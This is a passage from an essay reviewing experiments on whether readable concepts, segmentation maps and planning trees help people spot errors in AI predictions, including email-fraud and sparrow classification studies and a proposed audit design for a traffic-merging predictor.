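Seeing the concepts improved play significantly on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042). If seeing them had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve play further.

Players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often than the others, in 87% of cases compared with 77%. The increase comes from counting the moves that the model suggested after they had changed its concepts. They agreed with its original suggestion in 77% of cases, the same as the others. Furby and colleagues interpret the increase as greater trust, some of it misplaced, because accuracy didn't rise with it. But some players may have adjusted the concepts until the model's suggestion matched their own choice.

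### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, made up of two studies. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow was in a photograph, with the help of concepts such as "striped chest". Each model used six concepts. Everyone judged ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model classified eight of them correctly. The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

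| | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and concepts that people can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

All three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy on emails, but only the two versions with concepts did so on sparrows. The three kinds of help didn't differ significantly from one another in either study, so these results don't establish that concepts are better than a label alone.

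The results for the model's mistakes are more relevant to an audit. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so being right meant rejecting the model's label. We can calculate from the overall accuracy that both groups wrongly rejected about 13% of the correct labels. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people tell wrong labels from right ones without making them more suspicious in general. A rough calculation from these averages puts *d*′ at about 1.3 with labels only and 1.6 with concepts.

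This is the best evidence here that readable concepts help people notice errors, but it is weak. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and each person saw only two misclassified emails, drawn from a pool of six. The result didn't recur with sparrows, where the groups differed significantly only on photographs the model had classified correctly. Judging by the reported averages, people without help got about 69% of the misclassified sparrows right, compared with 60% for people who could change the concepts. That difference wasn't significant, but it suggests that a wrong label can mislead people even when they can inspect the concepts behind it.

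People were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones; for emails, they changed 22% and 9%. People were right about 88% of the sparrow photographs on which they had changed a concept, and 79% of the others. For emails, they were right equally often whether or not they had changed a concept.

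About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest classified 86% of the sparrows correctly, significantly more than the 79% that people who saw only the label classified correctly. The people who changed concepts may simply have been more diligent. Bogani and colleagues think diligence can't fully explain the result, because leaving out people who never changed a concept made no comparable difference with emails. But diligence could matter more when comparing unfamiliar birds than when reading an email.

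The email concepts were also harder to judge. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they initially agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. The email model classified 92% of emails correctly, even though it detected a request to open an attachment in only 7% of the test emails labelled as having one. People who judged the model by its concepts might therefore trust its classifications too little. In the sparrow study, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed slightly more likely to reject a correct classification when some of its concepts were wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

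The display also omitted the strength of each detection, which the model used, and showed each concept only as detected or not detected. The instructions told participants that the same pattern of boxes could lead to different labels.

In other ways, the conditions favoured concepts. The models had only six, and the researchers chose sparrow photographs that showed all six and checked the labels by hand.

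### Locating the faulty part

A readable middle stage ought to be most useful when someone already knows that a prediction is wrong and wants to know why. In 2018, Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google's DeepMind published a system for retinal scans that has such a stage. According to the editorial *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, one neural network marks the signs of disease on a three-dimensional scan of the retina, and a second uses the resulting map to give a diagnosis and a recommendation, such as an urgent referral. The editorial reports that the system matches or exceeds clinical experts and covers more than 50 conditions.

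If the system misses a disease, a clinician can check the map for the source of the error. A missing pocket of fluid suggests that the first network failed, while a correct map suggests that the second did. The clinician can't trace the reasoning further, because the step from map to diagnosis is also a neural network. Comparing the system's accuracy with that of experts doesn't show whether the map helps people find the system's mistakes.

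In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) had 30 optometrists each assess 30 cases of suspected retinal disease: ten without AI, ten with an AI diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and a map of the scan. To find out whether the map helps clinicians find more errors, one has to compare the last two conditions, because an improvement over working without AI could come from the diagnosis alone.

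*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest experiment to an audit of a game-solving predictor. The agent in the study plays a complex strategy game by searching through a tree of possible moves. Neural networks estimate what each move will lead to and how good the resulting position is, much as the preference revelation net supplies numbers to a solver. The positions and moves in the tree are readable, and a small group of AI experts and developers who examined the trees found several significant flaws that came from inaccurate learning.

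In the case study by Lam and colleagues, the tree as a whole was too complex for experts to understand, but they could still find individual steps that made no sense. Someone might check the merging predictor the same way, one desired speed or one expected order at a time. However, the case study shows only that experts can find flaws this way, not that they find more than they would with an ordinary network. A readable game position is also easier to check than a driver's preference, because people can see what actually happened after a move.

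None of these experiments compares people auditing a predictor based on preferences or equilibria with people auditing an ordinary network. Such a study could give two groups of engineers the same forecasts. One group would also see the desired speeds and the expected order of the cars, while the other would have good tools for examining an ordinary network. The researchers would need to plant some of the faults, for example by raising one desired speed by 5 m/s, so that they knew which part was to blame. They could then count the wrong forecasts each group flagged, the right ones it flagged by mistake, and the faults it traced to the correct part.

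### What software can check without people

Many audits involve no human participants. They can establish how a system behaves when its input or its concepts change. For instance, the audit of bird classifiers showed that scores for wing concepts often depended on the bird's head.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used software to test whether the names given to a network's units depend on the images used to choose them. They named 123 units of a scene classifier twice, using a different collection of labelled images each time, and 60 units received very different names. One was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. They also found that a simple model learned 200 bird species far more easily than the concepts meant to explain them. The median score, adjusted for how common each species or concept is, was 66% for species and 2% for concepts. This makes it doubtful that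 a network identifies species by first recognising the concepts.

Faithfulness tests can show that an explanation is wrong, but not that a correct one will be useful. The weights in the apartment experiments were exactly the ones the model used, so they would have passed any such test, yet people who saw them corrected fewer of the model's mistakes in three of the four experiments.

Software can also draw people's attention to cases that need it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual inputs, which would automate the warning that worked in their last experiment. For the merging predictor, a program could flag every desired speed that is far above the driver's past speed. It could also test whether desired speeds rise when a lorry is close behind, but only if the data included lorries.
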